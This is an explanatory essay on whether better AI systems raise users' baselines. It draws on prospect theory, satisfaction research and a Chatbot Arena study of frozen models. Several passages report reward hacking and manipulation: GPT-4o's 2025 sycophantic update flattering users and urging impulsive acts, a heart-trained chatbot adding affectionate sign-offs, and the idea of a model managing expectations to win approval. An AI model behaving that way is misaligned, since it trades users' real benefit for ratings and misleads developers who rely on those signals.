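# Reference-dependent satisfaction with AI: do better systems raise users' baselines?

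## What does it mean to judge an AI system against a reference point?

People usually judge what they get partly by comparing it with something else, such as what they expected or what they had before. What they compare it with is called a reference point, or baseline. Psychologists and economists call a judgment reference-dependent when it depends at least partly on the distance from that point. A flat that felt large to someone as a student feels cramped after they have lived in a house for some years. The same can happen with software, and AI systems have improved so quickly that a baseline formed in one year may be out of date the next.

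Suppose that in the spring of 2023 a job applicant gives a chatbot some rough notes and asks for a cover letter. The chatbot writes a fluent page in seconds. The applicant has never seen software do this, is delighted, and clicks thumbs up. A year later, after using better systems, the same person gives the same notes to the same version of the same model and gets an identical letter. This time the applicant notices the stock phrases and the missing detail about the last job, and clicks thumbs down.

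The case is invented, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that people grew harsher in this way towards models that had not changed. The case raises two questions. One is whether good answers, once familiar, raise the baseline for judging the next one. The other concerns systems that learn from such clicks. Developers train AI models partly on signs that users are satisfied, and satisfaction depends on expectations as well as on help. A model might therefore win more approval by lowering what people expect than by helping them more. Such expectation management would raise satisfaction without changing what people get.

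### How users' approval enters AI development

A satisfaction metric is any measure based on users' approval. The most familiar is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating under a chatbot's answer. Some services use stars, a heart or a survey. Other metrics are based on comparisons, in which the user sees two answers side by side and picks the better one.

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, collects both relative and absolute verdicts. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad." Picking a winner is a relative verdict, which requires only comparing the two answers on the screen. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict about whether the answers are good enough. The term "absolute" is a little misleading, because this verdict depends on a reference point. As Chen and colleagues explain, the voter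 has to hold a standard in mind to reach it. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, star ratings and most survey questions also ask for absolute verdicts.

Companies can also infer approval from behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list several such signals at Meta, including whether users continue the conversation, the sentiment of their next message, and whether they return the next day. Researchers can also use another model to infer approval. *How People Use ChatGPT*, in a passage that National Review quotes, compares types of message by direct user feedback and by a classifier that estimates satisfaction.

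These signals reach the model through its training. Developers first train a base model to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two steps. The company fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

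People cannot rate every response that a model writes in training, so developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers adjust it until its scores fit the annotators' choices. A common rule for turning scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

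P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and developers use those scores as the reward for training the main model.

Annotators work from written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. Han and colleagues therefore built a reward model from the hearts that users can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so the team assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. The model predicts the probability of a heart from the conversation and the response. The team then trained a chatbot on this prediction and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.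 In live tests, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them.

The Meta researchers treat a heart as a proxy for satisfaction, which they chose partly because it correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation does not show whether continued use did users any good.

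Companies also use approval after training, when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The applicant's second click could therefore count against a model twice, as training data and as evidence about whether an update was an improvement.

### Gains, losses and the value function

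The best-known formal account of reference dependence is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Economists had usually assumed that people value their final wealth. In prospect theory they value gains and losses, counted from a reference point. The curve that converts a gain or loss into subjective value has a kink at that point and falls more steeply on the side of losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on it. Where x is the distance from the reference point in dollars,

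v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, an effect called diminishing sensitivity. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a shortfall than to an equal gain.

A gain of $10 has a value of 10^0.88, or about 7.6, and a loss of $10 has a value of −2.25 times that, or about −17.1. Someone who wins $10 and then loses $10, and who feels each as a separate event, ends up 9.5 units of value down with the same amount of money as before. Diminishing sensitivity has a smaller effect. A gain of $20 is worth about 14.0, so the second $10 adds 6.4, compared with 7.6 for the first.

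The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums on a computer over three one-hour sessions. The group was small and unusual, but its answers clearly show loss aversion. An even chance of losing $25 or winning $61 was as attractive to them as not gambling. When the possible loss was $100, the possible win had to be $202.

Another pair of problems from the experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. The students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and said how large the win would have to be to make up for a $30 increase in the possible loss, to $50. The median answer was $112, or $62 more than before. In the companion problem every given amount was $70 higher, so that nobody could lose anything. The gamble paid $50 or $120, and the lower prize fell by $30, to $20. The median answer was now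 $149, an increase of only $29, so the students wanted about twice as much compensation for the same $30 when it added to a loss as when it reduced a gain.

The arithmetic, applied by analogy to the cover letter, shows why a higher baseline could matter so much. Suppose the letter's quality is 60 on a scale of 100. In 2023 the applicant expects 50, so the letter is a gain of 10, with a value of 7.6. In 2024 the applicant expects 70, so the same letter is a loss of 10, with a value of −17.1. The applicant's judgment drops by nearly 25 units although the quality is unchanged, and more than two thirds of the drop comes from the loss.

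These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate how anyone rates chatbots. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to explain choices under risk. Half of the theory describes how people weigh probabilities, which has no counterpart when a user clicks thumbs-down. They inferred the theory's values from choices between sums of money, whereas a rating reports an experience. Quality also has no natural unit that would make a ten-point rise the same size as a ten-point fall. The 1992 version takes the neutral point as given, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory existed of how people frame outcomes. Understanding ratings and moving baselines therefore requires other research.

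### Expectations and familiarity

Marketing research supplies the account of ratings. Expectation disconfirmation is the gap between what a person expected and what the person judges they received. Richard Oliver, a marketing scholar, made it central to satisfaction in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), which models satisfaction as a function of both the expectation and the gap, and supports the model with a two-stage field study of people who did or did not have a flu inoculation. With P for perceived performance and E for expectation, the gap is

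D = P − E

A positive gap (D) raises satisfaction and a negative one lowers it. Researchers either compute the gap from two separate answers or ask people whether a product was better or worse than they had expected.

A mediocre product can therefore satisfy its users. *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a reference article from Newcastle University, gives the example of early versions of Windows, which were unstable but which many people found very useful because they had no settled expectation of stability. The applicant of 2023 similarly had no settled expectations.

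But D does not fully explain satisfaction. A laboratory experiment in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance also affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and of the gap. To some extent, then, people like a good product because it is good, whatever their baseline. Expectations can also work in the opposite direction, pulling a rating towards what the person expected (assimilation) rather than pushing it away (contrast). The Newcastle article suggests that assimilation is more likely when performance is hard to evaluate, as with complex technologies. This seems to apply to a long chatbot answer on an unfamiliar subject.

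Bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones do, which resembles loss aversion, but it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 2.25 to a star rating. The two theories also differ in timing, since prospect theory concerns a decision that someone has yet to make and disconfirmation theory concerns a judgment after the event. In its original form, disconfirmation theory treats the expectation as fixed before purchase, but critics cited in the same article have objected that expectations change with time, knowledge and experience.

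Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a pleasant or unpleasant response over time as people get used to a lasting change. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* traces the modern discussion to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. They compared the process to a treadmill, because as circumstances improve, the standard rises with them and people feel much as they did before. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being*, by Luhmann and Intelisano, quotes their description of subjective pleasure as "by its very nature transient". How far people really adapt has to be measured, and it varies by domain. Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic adaptation* (1999) reviewed eight domains, including noise, bereavement, food and wealth.

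Psychologists distinguish two processes that make a response fade. In the first, the neutral point shifts, but people remain as sensitive as ever to differences around it. An employee who has got used to a higher salary, for example, is still pleased by a bonus. In the second, desensitisation, the response itself weakens and differences matter less. An AI user whose neutral point has shifted will be harder to please but will still tell a better answer from a worse one, whereas a desensitised user may stop caring which one they get.

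Adaptation can also occur when expectations are met. A person may know exactly what a chatbot will produce and receive exactly that, so that D is zero, yet no longer feel the delight they felt early on. Because a rating is not the same as a feeling, their rating may or may not fall as the delight fades.

### Four meanings of satisfaction

When people say that users are satisfied with an AI product, they may mean that its output is good, or that users feel pleased, rate it highly or benefit from it. The distinction matters because a baseline can affect one of these without affecting another.

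An output's quality depends only on the output and the task. The code must run, for example, and the letter must be accurate and suit the job. Perceived quality also depends on the reader, who finds more faults by looking harder. Chen and colleagues treat closer scrutiny and a higher threshold for acceptance as separate ways a judge can become pickier. Either would explain the applicant's second click.

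The feeling is the user's pleasure, relief or irritation. In *Is Happiness Relative?*, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues that happiness is only partly relative. On his view, contentment is largely a comparison of life with standards for how it should be, but happiness also depends on how people feel, and so on basic needs that do not adjust to every condition. If the point applies to software, users might still feel relief at finishing a dreaded form after the tool that helped is no longer new.

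Ratings depend on who chooses to give them and on what the button seems to mean. In Han and colleagues' data, hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. When the team optimized too hard for predicted hearts, the model began to close its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which don't make the answers more useful. The reward model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

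Benefit is how much better off a person is for using the system, whether or not they notice it. Even a sincere rating can fail to reflect it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave to conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than the overall average. The paper acknowledges that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply at the same moment. The potential for harm also doesn't mean that harm occurred. Even so, it is hard to treat these ratings as a measure of benefit.

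OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it. But the model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

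Benefit also depends on a comparison, with what would have happened if the person had not used the system. That alternative can change for reasons unrelated to psychology. In 2023 the applicant's alternative was perhaps to spend an evening struggling to write the letter. In 2024 it was a better letter from a newer model, and employers were reading many more letters of the same kind. The old letter may then have been less useful to the applicant, in which case the thumbs down reflected that loss as well as any adaptation.

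## What sets people's reference points, and how far do they adapt?

The cover letter calculation used 50 and 70 as the quality the applicant expected in 2023 and 2024, but gave no source for those numbers. Researchers have proposed at least four sources for a person's reference point: what they have now, what they recently expected, the average of what they have experienced, and what other people have. These often coincide, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they lead to different predictions when a product improves.

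### Four accounts of the reference point

Economists have most often assumed that the reference point is the status quo. The classic evidence is the endowment effect, in which people randomly given an object in an experiment value it more than people who were not given one, apparently because giving it up feels like a loss. For software, the status quo is the version someone uses now. An upgrade therefore counts as a gain until the person comes to see the new version as the status quo, and the account does not specify how long that takes.

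Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that people's reference points are their recent expectations rather than the status quo. They note that in nearly all the experiments that seemed to support the status quo, people could reasonably expect to keep what they had, so both accounts made the same prediction. Outside the laboratory, the predictions differ. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even though the money makes the employee richer. Someone who misses a concert they expected to attend is disappointed, while someone who never planned to go feels nothing, although the status quo is the same for both. John List found a clear endowment effect among inexperienced collectors of sports cards but a much smaller and statistically insignificant one among experienced collectors. The result fits the theory if experienced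 traders expect to part with the cards they acquire, though List did not measure that expectation directly.

In a simple form, their formula is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets and r is the reference point. The first term, m(c), is consumption utility, the worth of the outcome in itself. The second is gain–loss utility, and its function μ has the same kink as the curve in prospect theory. Suppose m is the quality of the cover letter, and μ leaves gains unchanged and doubles losses. A letter of quality 60 then gives a total utility of 60 + 10 = 70 to an applicant who expected 50, and 60 − 20 = 40 to one who expected 70. If the applicant expected exactly 60, the second term is zero and the total is 60.

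Now suppose the quality rises to 70 and the applicant fully expects it. The total is 70, with no feeling of gain. In plain prospect theory, a fully expected 60 and a fully expected 70 both have a value of zero, but under this formula the person with the better letter is still 10 units better off. An improvement can therefore stop feeling like a gain and still benefit the user. The formula doesn't determine whether a thumbs-up reflects the feeling of gain or the benefit, because Kőszegi and Rabin built it to explain choices.

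Because the reference point depends on recent expectations, it lags behind current beliefs. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it will not arrive changes their belief at once but still feels a loss. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) develops a model in which changes in beliefs about present and future consumption themselves cause pleasure or pain. In that model, users might enjoy part of an upgrade when a company announces it, leaving less to enjoy when it arrives.

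Both models assume that people's expectations are rational, which in the 2006 paper means people correctly predict their circumstances and their own reactions. Kőszegi and Rabin call this assumption extreme. The assumption seems especially doubtful for a product someone has never used, like the applicant's first chatbot.

The oldest of the four accounts looks to the past. The psychologist Harry Helson developed his theory of the adaptation level to explain colour vision, and Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces its path from there into the psychology of behaviour and eventually economics. The adaptation level is the level of a stimulus that produces no response, and Helson proposed that it equals the average of past levels. A simple average treats last year's dinner like last week's, however, so later researchers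 have often used a weighted version, which Frederick and Loewenstein set out:

AL(t) = a × X(t−1) + (1 − a) × AL(t−1)

X is the level a person experiences, AL is the adaptation level, and a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. If a is 0.5, the baseline moves halfway towards the latest experience each time. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week in the life of an encyclopedia salesman who has always sold three sets a day:

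| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Difference | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

If a seller makes five sales on Tuesday, twelve on Wednesday and five on Friday, Friday feels worse than Tuesday because Wednesday raised the seller's reference point. By Sunday the disappointment has nearly gone. Similarly, one brilliant answer from a chatbot could make the next few ordinary ones disappointing.

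Frederick and Loewenstein also list cases that the formula misses. Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in 1917 wrote of feeling poor for the rest of their lives, so a distant experience can outweigh many recent ones. A Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's salary disappointing, because people don't regard the two as comparable. Michal Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations, so a baseline would rise faster than it falls. Some things are pleasant even when they are no better than usual. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the formula for this, large for pizza and small for exam grades, which people judge mostly by comparison. A chatbot's answer may fall between the two, since it saves effort however it compares with the last one.

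The remaining account is that reference points come from other people. In 1949 the economist James Duesenberry argued that households judge their consumption by what other households consume. Giving everyone a better chatbot on the same day would not improve anyone's position relative to others. But someone who hears colleagues praise a newer system may become dissatisfied with their own without having tried the newer one.

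The differences are easiest to see for a product of quality 60 when everyone so far has had 60. Each entry is only the distance from the reference point, without consumption utility or loss aversion, and the average uses a = 0.5.

| Reference point | Surprise upgrade to 70 | Upgrade to 70 that users fully expected | Product stays at 60 while rivals reach 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | +10 until 70 becomes the status quo | +10 until 70 becomes the status quo | 0 |
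| Recent expectations | +10 until users expect 70 | 0 | 0 if users still expect 60 from this product, −10 if they expect 70 |
| Average of past experience | +10, then +5, then +2.5 | +10, then +5, then +2.5 | 0 for people who use nothing else, negative for people who have used the rivals |
| What others have | 0 if everyone gets it | 0 if everyone gets it | −10 if others use the rivals |

The last column describes the applicant's second click. If the status quo is an unchanged model, the same letter should seem as good as before. The other accounts allow a loss, depending on what the applicant has tried, expects or has heard about. People may also combine them. Frederick and Loewenstein describe "feedforward", in which people adapt to a change before it comes. For example, the income that people consider sufficient depends partly on what they expect to earn later, and prisoners often find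 the last days of a sentence the most frustrating.

### When people expect a range

Chatbot users seldom expect one exact level of quality, because the same request can produce a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Kőszegi and Rabin account for such uncertainty by comparing an outcome with every outcome the person thought possible, weighting each comparison by how likely that possible outcome was. Suppose someone expects an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50. That is a gain of $50 compared with $0 and a loss of $50 compared with $100. If losses count twice as much as gains, the average is (50 − 100) / 2 = −25, so the person is disappointed. Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence on whether people react this way, or whether relief at avoiding $0 outweighs regret about missing $100.

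Back and Spann (2022), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Customer Satisfaction*, adapted the idea to satisfaction and tested it. They predict that a wider range of expectations makes people harder to satisfy, because comparisons with better outcomes weigh more than comparisons with worse ones. They also predict that a wider range reduces both disappointment and delight, because of diminishing sensitivity. For example, if the value curve has an exponent of 0.5, an outcome of 1 has a value of 1 to someone who was certain of getting 0. If the person instead thought −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, the gaps are 2, 1 and 0, and their values are 1.41, 1 and 0, which average 0.80.

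In the online experiment, 384 Americans imagined that their refrigerator had broken and that they had ordered a new one. Some read that it would arrive in 6–8 days and others in 2–12 days, so both ranges were centered on day 7. Each participant then rated seven imagined delivery times, from 1 to 13 days, on 11-point scales, and said which delivery time would leave them neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The median answer was 8 days for the narrow range and 7 days for the wide one, so people who were less sure what to expect did need a faster delivery to avoid being dissatisfied.

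As predicted, satisfaction also changed less per day with the wide range. With the narrow range, each day later than a person's neutral point lowered satisfaction by about 1.2 points, and each day earlier raised it by about 0.5. With the wide range, the figures were about 0.8 and 0.4. In both groups, a day's delay mattered roughly twice as much as a day gained, close to the loss aversion Tversky and Kahneman found with money.

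The experiment supports the predicted difference between the groups but not the predicted levels. If people expected delivery on day 7 on average, then under the model, loss aversion should make the neutral point earlier than day 7 in both groups, but the medians were day 7 and day 8. The experiment also measured reactions to deliveries that people only imagined.

The field study used 15,463 Amazon reviews of 45 Bluetooth speakers in Germany. Back and Spann used the average of a speaker's earlier star ratings to measure what a new buyer expected, and the spread of those ratings to measure the buyer's uncertainty. They measured actual performance by the speaker's score from the consumer-testing organisation Stiftung Warentest. When a speaker fell short of expectations, the shortfall lowered ratings less if buyers were more uncertain. They found no such difference when a speaker exceeded expectations,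 perhaps because the average rating was already 4.5 out of 5 stars, which left little room for higher ratings.

Ratings were also slightly lower when uncertainty was greater, which Back and Spann interpret as a sign of a higher neutral point. But the correlation was only −0.055, and mixed reviews may just mean that some of the speakers were faulty. The experiment is better evidence because it varied only the range. If its result carries over to chatbots, an erratic model would have to do better than its own average to satisfy people, but its worst answers would anger them less than the same answers from a reliable model.

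### Do expectations outrun quality?

Claes Fornell, who founded the American Customer Satisfaction Index, doubts that rising expectations explain much dissatisfaction. In *The Satisfied Customer*, Fornell (2017) calls it a myth that expectations rise much faster than quality, and says companies with falling satisfaction scores commonly use it as an excuse. He writes that the index, a large survey of customers across US industries, shows that customers' expectations are "essentially rational and adaptive". People who buy a product repeatedly learn what it is like, and in aggregate their expectations stay close to the quality they get.

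The article, adapted from his book, gives no figures for this, so the argument rests on his summary of the data. It is also compatible with a moving baseline, because if expectations follow quality, better products raise them. Fornell denies only that expectations rise beyond quality and lower satisfaction. In the table's terms, a gain shrinks to zero as users learn, but it doesn't become a loss. On his account, falling satisfaction scores are therefore more likely to reflect a problem with the product than customers expecting too much.

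Fornell makes an exception where quality varies greatly over time, which seems true of AI systems. A person who used three models in a year may have no firm expectation of what the next one will do. If people base their expectations of chatbots in general on the best one they have tried, those expectations could be accurate for the market but too high for an older model.

He also distinguishes expectation as a prediction from expectation as a standard. As a frequent flyer, he predicts long waits and crowded planes, and most airlines meet that prediction, but he still isn't satisfied, because his standard for good service is higher. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula can account for this, since bad service that a passenger fully expects still has low consumption utility. Oliver's gap, D, explains it less well if E is only a prediction, because D is then about zero. Likewise, an applicant could predict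 every stock phrase in the letter and still click thumbs down.

One of Fornell's cases suggests that a standard can work as a threshold. Customers of a department store became upset if they waited more than 60 seconds at the till, and they were as upset at 65 seconds as at 90. They preferred 30 seconds to 60. But when the store paid for extra cashiers to cut the average wait to 20 seconds, customers were no more satisfied and bought no more. Fornell concludes that companies should meet expectations but generally not exceed them, since buyers soon come to expect the better service.

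### How far do people adapt?

Frederick and Loewenstein's review opens by contrasting people who stay cheerful in terrible conditions with others who never recover from a single event. But one small study has done the most to persuade people that adaptation is nearly complete. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims were less happy than the controls, but still above the middle of the scale.

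The study is weak evidence. With about 22 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate lasting benefit from the money. They also questioned people only once, after the event, so they couldn't know whether the winners had returned to an earlier level or had started at a different one. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald later followed Britons over time and found that winners of medium-sized prizes still had better mental wellbeing two years afterwards.

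In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated from the 1978 data that the paralysed group was about 0.75 of a standard deviation less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference. They add that a score above the midpoint is not evidence of adaptation, since most people score above it. To show adaptation, researchers have to compare people with their own earlier scores or with others who did not go through the event.

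Studies that followed the same people for years found that adaptation varied with the event. Germans who married became happier for a short time and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most, but not quite all, of their earlier satisfaction. Unemployment and divorce had lasting negative effects. People with a total disability fell 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, and people who became disabled adapted very little, on average, over the next seven years. In a 17-year German panel, 24% of respondents had significantly different satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five.

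People returned to their baseline after marriage on average, but some stayed happier for years and others had a lasting drop in satisfaction. These changes varied almost as much from person to person as happiness had before the wedding. Diener and colleagues conclude that people have different set points, that these can change, and that pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. The later handbook chapter *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being* describes lasting change as now widely accepted, although most people's happiness is fairly stable.

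None of this work measured reactions to software. Marriage and disability affect most of a person's day, while a year's use of a chatbot may affect very little of it, so the rates of adaptation found for those events can't be applied to chatbots. Still, given these findings, it isn't safe to assume that users will adapt completely to a better system, or that those who adapt will do so at the same speed.

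Diener and colleagues also discuss a theory by Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler that people adapt to whatever stops drawing their attention. On this view, users would soon stop noticing fluent prose but would keep noticing invented facts that waste an hour of their time. Researchers had not yet tested the theory rigorously. Frederick and Loewenstein also describe sensitisation, the opposite of adaptation, in which a response grows with exposure, as with a disliked roommate. A chatbot's verbal habits might likewise annoy people more each month, with no change in what they expect. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a range of processes, involving judgment, coping and a person's surroundings as well as sensation.

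### Why adapt at all?

Frederick and Loewenstein give two reasons why people may be better off adapting, even to good circumstances. Adaptation protects the body from the damage that lasting fear or stress can do, and it keeps people sensitive to changes within their reach. To illustrate the second, they imagine a man who has just gone to prison. At first he is so miserable that the difference between a seven-foot cell and a nine-foot cell seems trivial. Once he has adapted, the larger cell looks much better, and he has a reason to try for it.

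Computer simulations support the idea that moving baselines can help learning. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan gave reinforcement-learning agents a reward that depended on prior expectations and comparison with a standard, as well as on the task. These agents were less happy, measured by the reward they experienced, than agents that responded to the task's reward alone, but they learned faster and did better at the task in a wide range of environments. Comparison led them to explore, and expectations helped most where rewards were rare or conditions kept changing. They did badly when comparison went unchecked or there were too many similar options.

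Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent should choose its own goals and arrives at a similar mechanism. Let V be the reward that an agent can really expect from a situation, with later rewards counting for less, and let V̂ be the agent's own estimate of it. An agent that maximises V may sit forever at the end of a maze, collecting the reward for having solved it. Gershman's agent maximises the difference

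U = V − V̂

and so seeks outcomes that are better than it expects. Once it has learned what the end of the maze is worth, V̂ equals V, the attraction falls to zero, and the agent looks for something new.

A more general version, αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) with α between 0 and 1, gives some weight to the reward itself. Suppose V is 10 and α is 0.3. At first the agent expects nothing (V̂ = 0), so the total is 3 + 7 = 10. Once it has learned the true value (V̂ = 10), the total is 3, so the pleasure has faded but not disappeared. This is similar in form to Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, which also has one term for the level and another for the gap, although they started from consumer choice and Gershman from machine learning.

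Gershman links the mechanism to hedonic adaptation and cites the study of lottery winners, but that study's problems make it weak support. A gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues provides better support. It found that people's happiness from moment to moment depended strongly on whether recent results had been better or worse than expected. Gershman presents the theory as unfinished, both as an algorithm and as an account of human goals. The simulations and the theory show that a moving baseline can be useful to a learner, but they don't show that human baselines evolved for that purpose.

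### Has the feeling changed, or the scale?

All of these accounts concern what people feel or choose, but researchers mostly observe ratings, and a rating can fall even when the feeling behind it has not changed. Health researchers found this problem when patients rated their quality of life before and after an illness, and they call it response shift. For example, a patient who rates a backache as 7 out of 10 may rate it as 4 after a painful operation, even if the ache has not eased, because the patient has learned what a 10 is like.

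Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz gave the standard account in 1999. They distinguish recalibration, as in the backache example, from changes in what people value and in how they understand the question. For instance, a patient who can no longer climb stairs may come to care more about friendships, or to think of "health" as being free of pain rather than being fit.

Any of these could explain the applicant's thumbs down. The applicant may be less pleased with the letter than in 2023. Or they may be just as pleased, but now use a thumbs up to mean "as good as the best I've seen" instead of "better than I could write". They may also have started to care more about accuracy than fluency, or to judge whether the letter would get an interview and not just whether it reads well. The click is the same in every case. Health researchers have methods for separating these changes, such as asking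 patients to re-rate their earlier condition by their present standards, but a thumbs-down button records none of the information these methods need.

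## Have people become harsher judges of AI models that did not change?

In the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought people were more likely "seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty has worn off". Users have made similar complaints about almost every popular model since. These complaints can come from a change in the model or in the person. To tell which, researchers need people to keep judging an unchanged model for months without knowing which model it is.

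Chatbot Arena had many models that did not change. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes that visitors cast on them between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that people became steadily harsher judges. The evidence for this trend is strong, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker. In several other cases, users complained that a product had got worse and were right.

### How the study works

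The Arena reveals the two models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter. The site also chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues went through the 129 models in its public log and kept the 106 that were frozen. These were either dated versions that a company publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, or open-weight models, which anyone can download as a finished file. They dropped the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because a company could put a newer model behind the same name.

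Their account of a vote is simple. Each voter sees some quality, q, in each answer and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short:

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter judges answer A's quality to be 55 and answer B's to be 60. With a threshold of 50, the voter picks B. With a threshold of 65, the voter rejects both, although B is still better than A. A voter who keeps the threshold at 50 but reads more closely might notice enough flaws to judge them at 45 and 48, and would also reject both. Either change makes the voter pickier. Rejections could also rise because the answers were worse, for instance if people had begun to ask harder questions.

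The raw share of rejections is weak evidence of whether people became harsher judges, because the Arena kept adding and retiring models. Chen and colleagues used a regression that gives every pair of models its own starting level and estimates the monthly trend only from changes within pairs. If voters reject a weak pair 30% of the time and a strong pair 10% of the time, replacing the weak pair with the strong one lowers the overall share but does not change the estimate. The estimate rises only if voters start to reject the weak pair more than 30% of the time, or the strong pair more than 10%.

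### The same models, rejected more often

Voters rejected a given pair of frozen models more often over time. The share of rejections grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. By August 2024, the estimated share for a given pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

However, few pairs stayed on the site that long. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that people judged for only about two months. The long-term rise is therefore an estimate that combines many short, overlapping periods. Fourteen pairs allow a more direct check, because each received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones, so the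 share rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points a month. One of these pairs was gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, which were among the strongest models of 2023.

The trend was slower, at 1.10 points a month, among pairs that people judged over at least six months. Most of these pairs were older open-weight models. So the direction of the change is more certain than the annual rate of about 21 points that Chen and colleagues derive from their main estimate.

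The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That figure showed no trend over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the data, changing by at most about 1.9 points in either direction while rejections rose by about 14 points. This counts against the idea that voters had become careless, since random clicking would have pushed the stronger model's share towards 50%. It also fits the idea that voters need no standard to judge which of two answers is better. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, but votes were few then and covered a small set of early models.

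Models across the whole site improved substantially. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a win as one and a tie as half. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues compare this to Brickman and Campbell's hedonic treadmill.

The two figures match partly by an accident of timing. The monthly share fell as low as 13.8% in between, and August 2024 was the highest month. The log covers only the first two weeks of that August, and traffic surged and rejections jumped in the second week. Without that week, the trend within pairs is 1.56 points a month, so the main finding holds, but the treadmill looks less exact.

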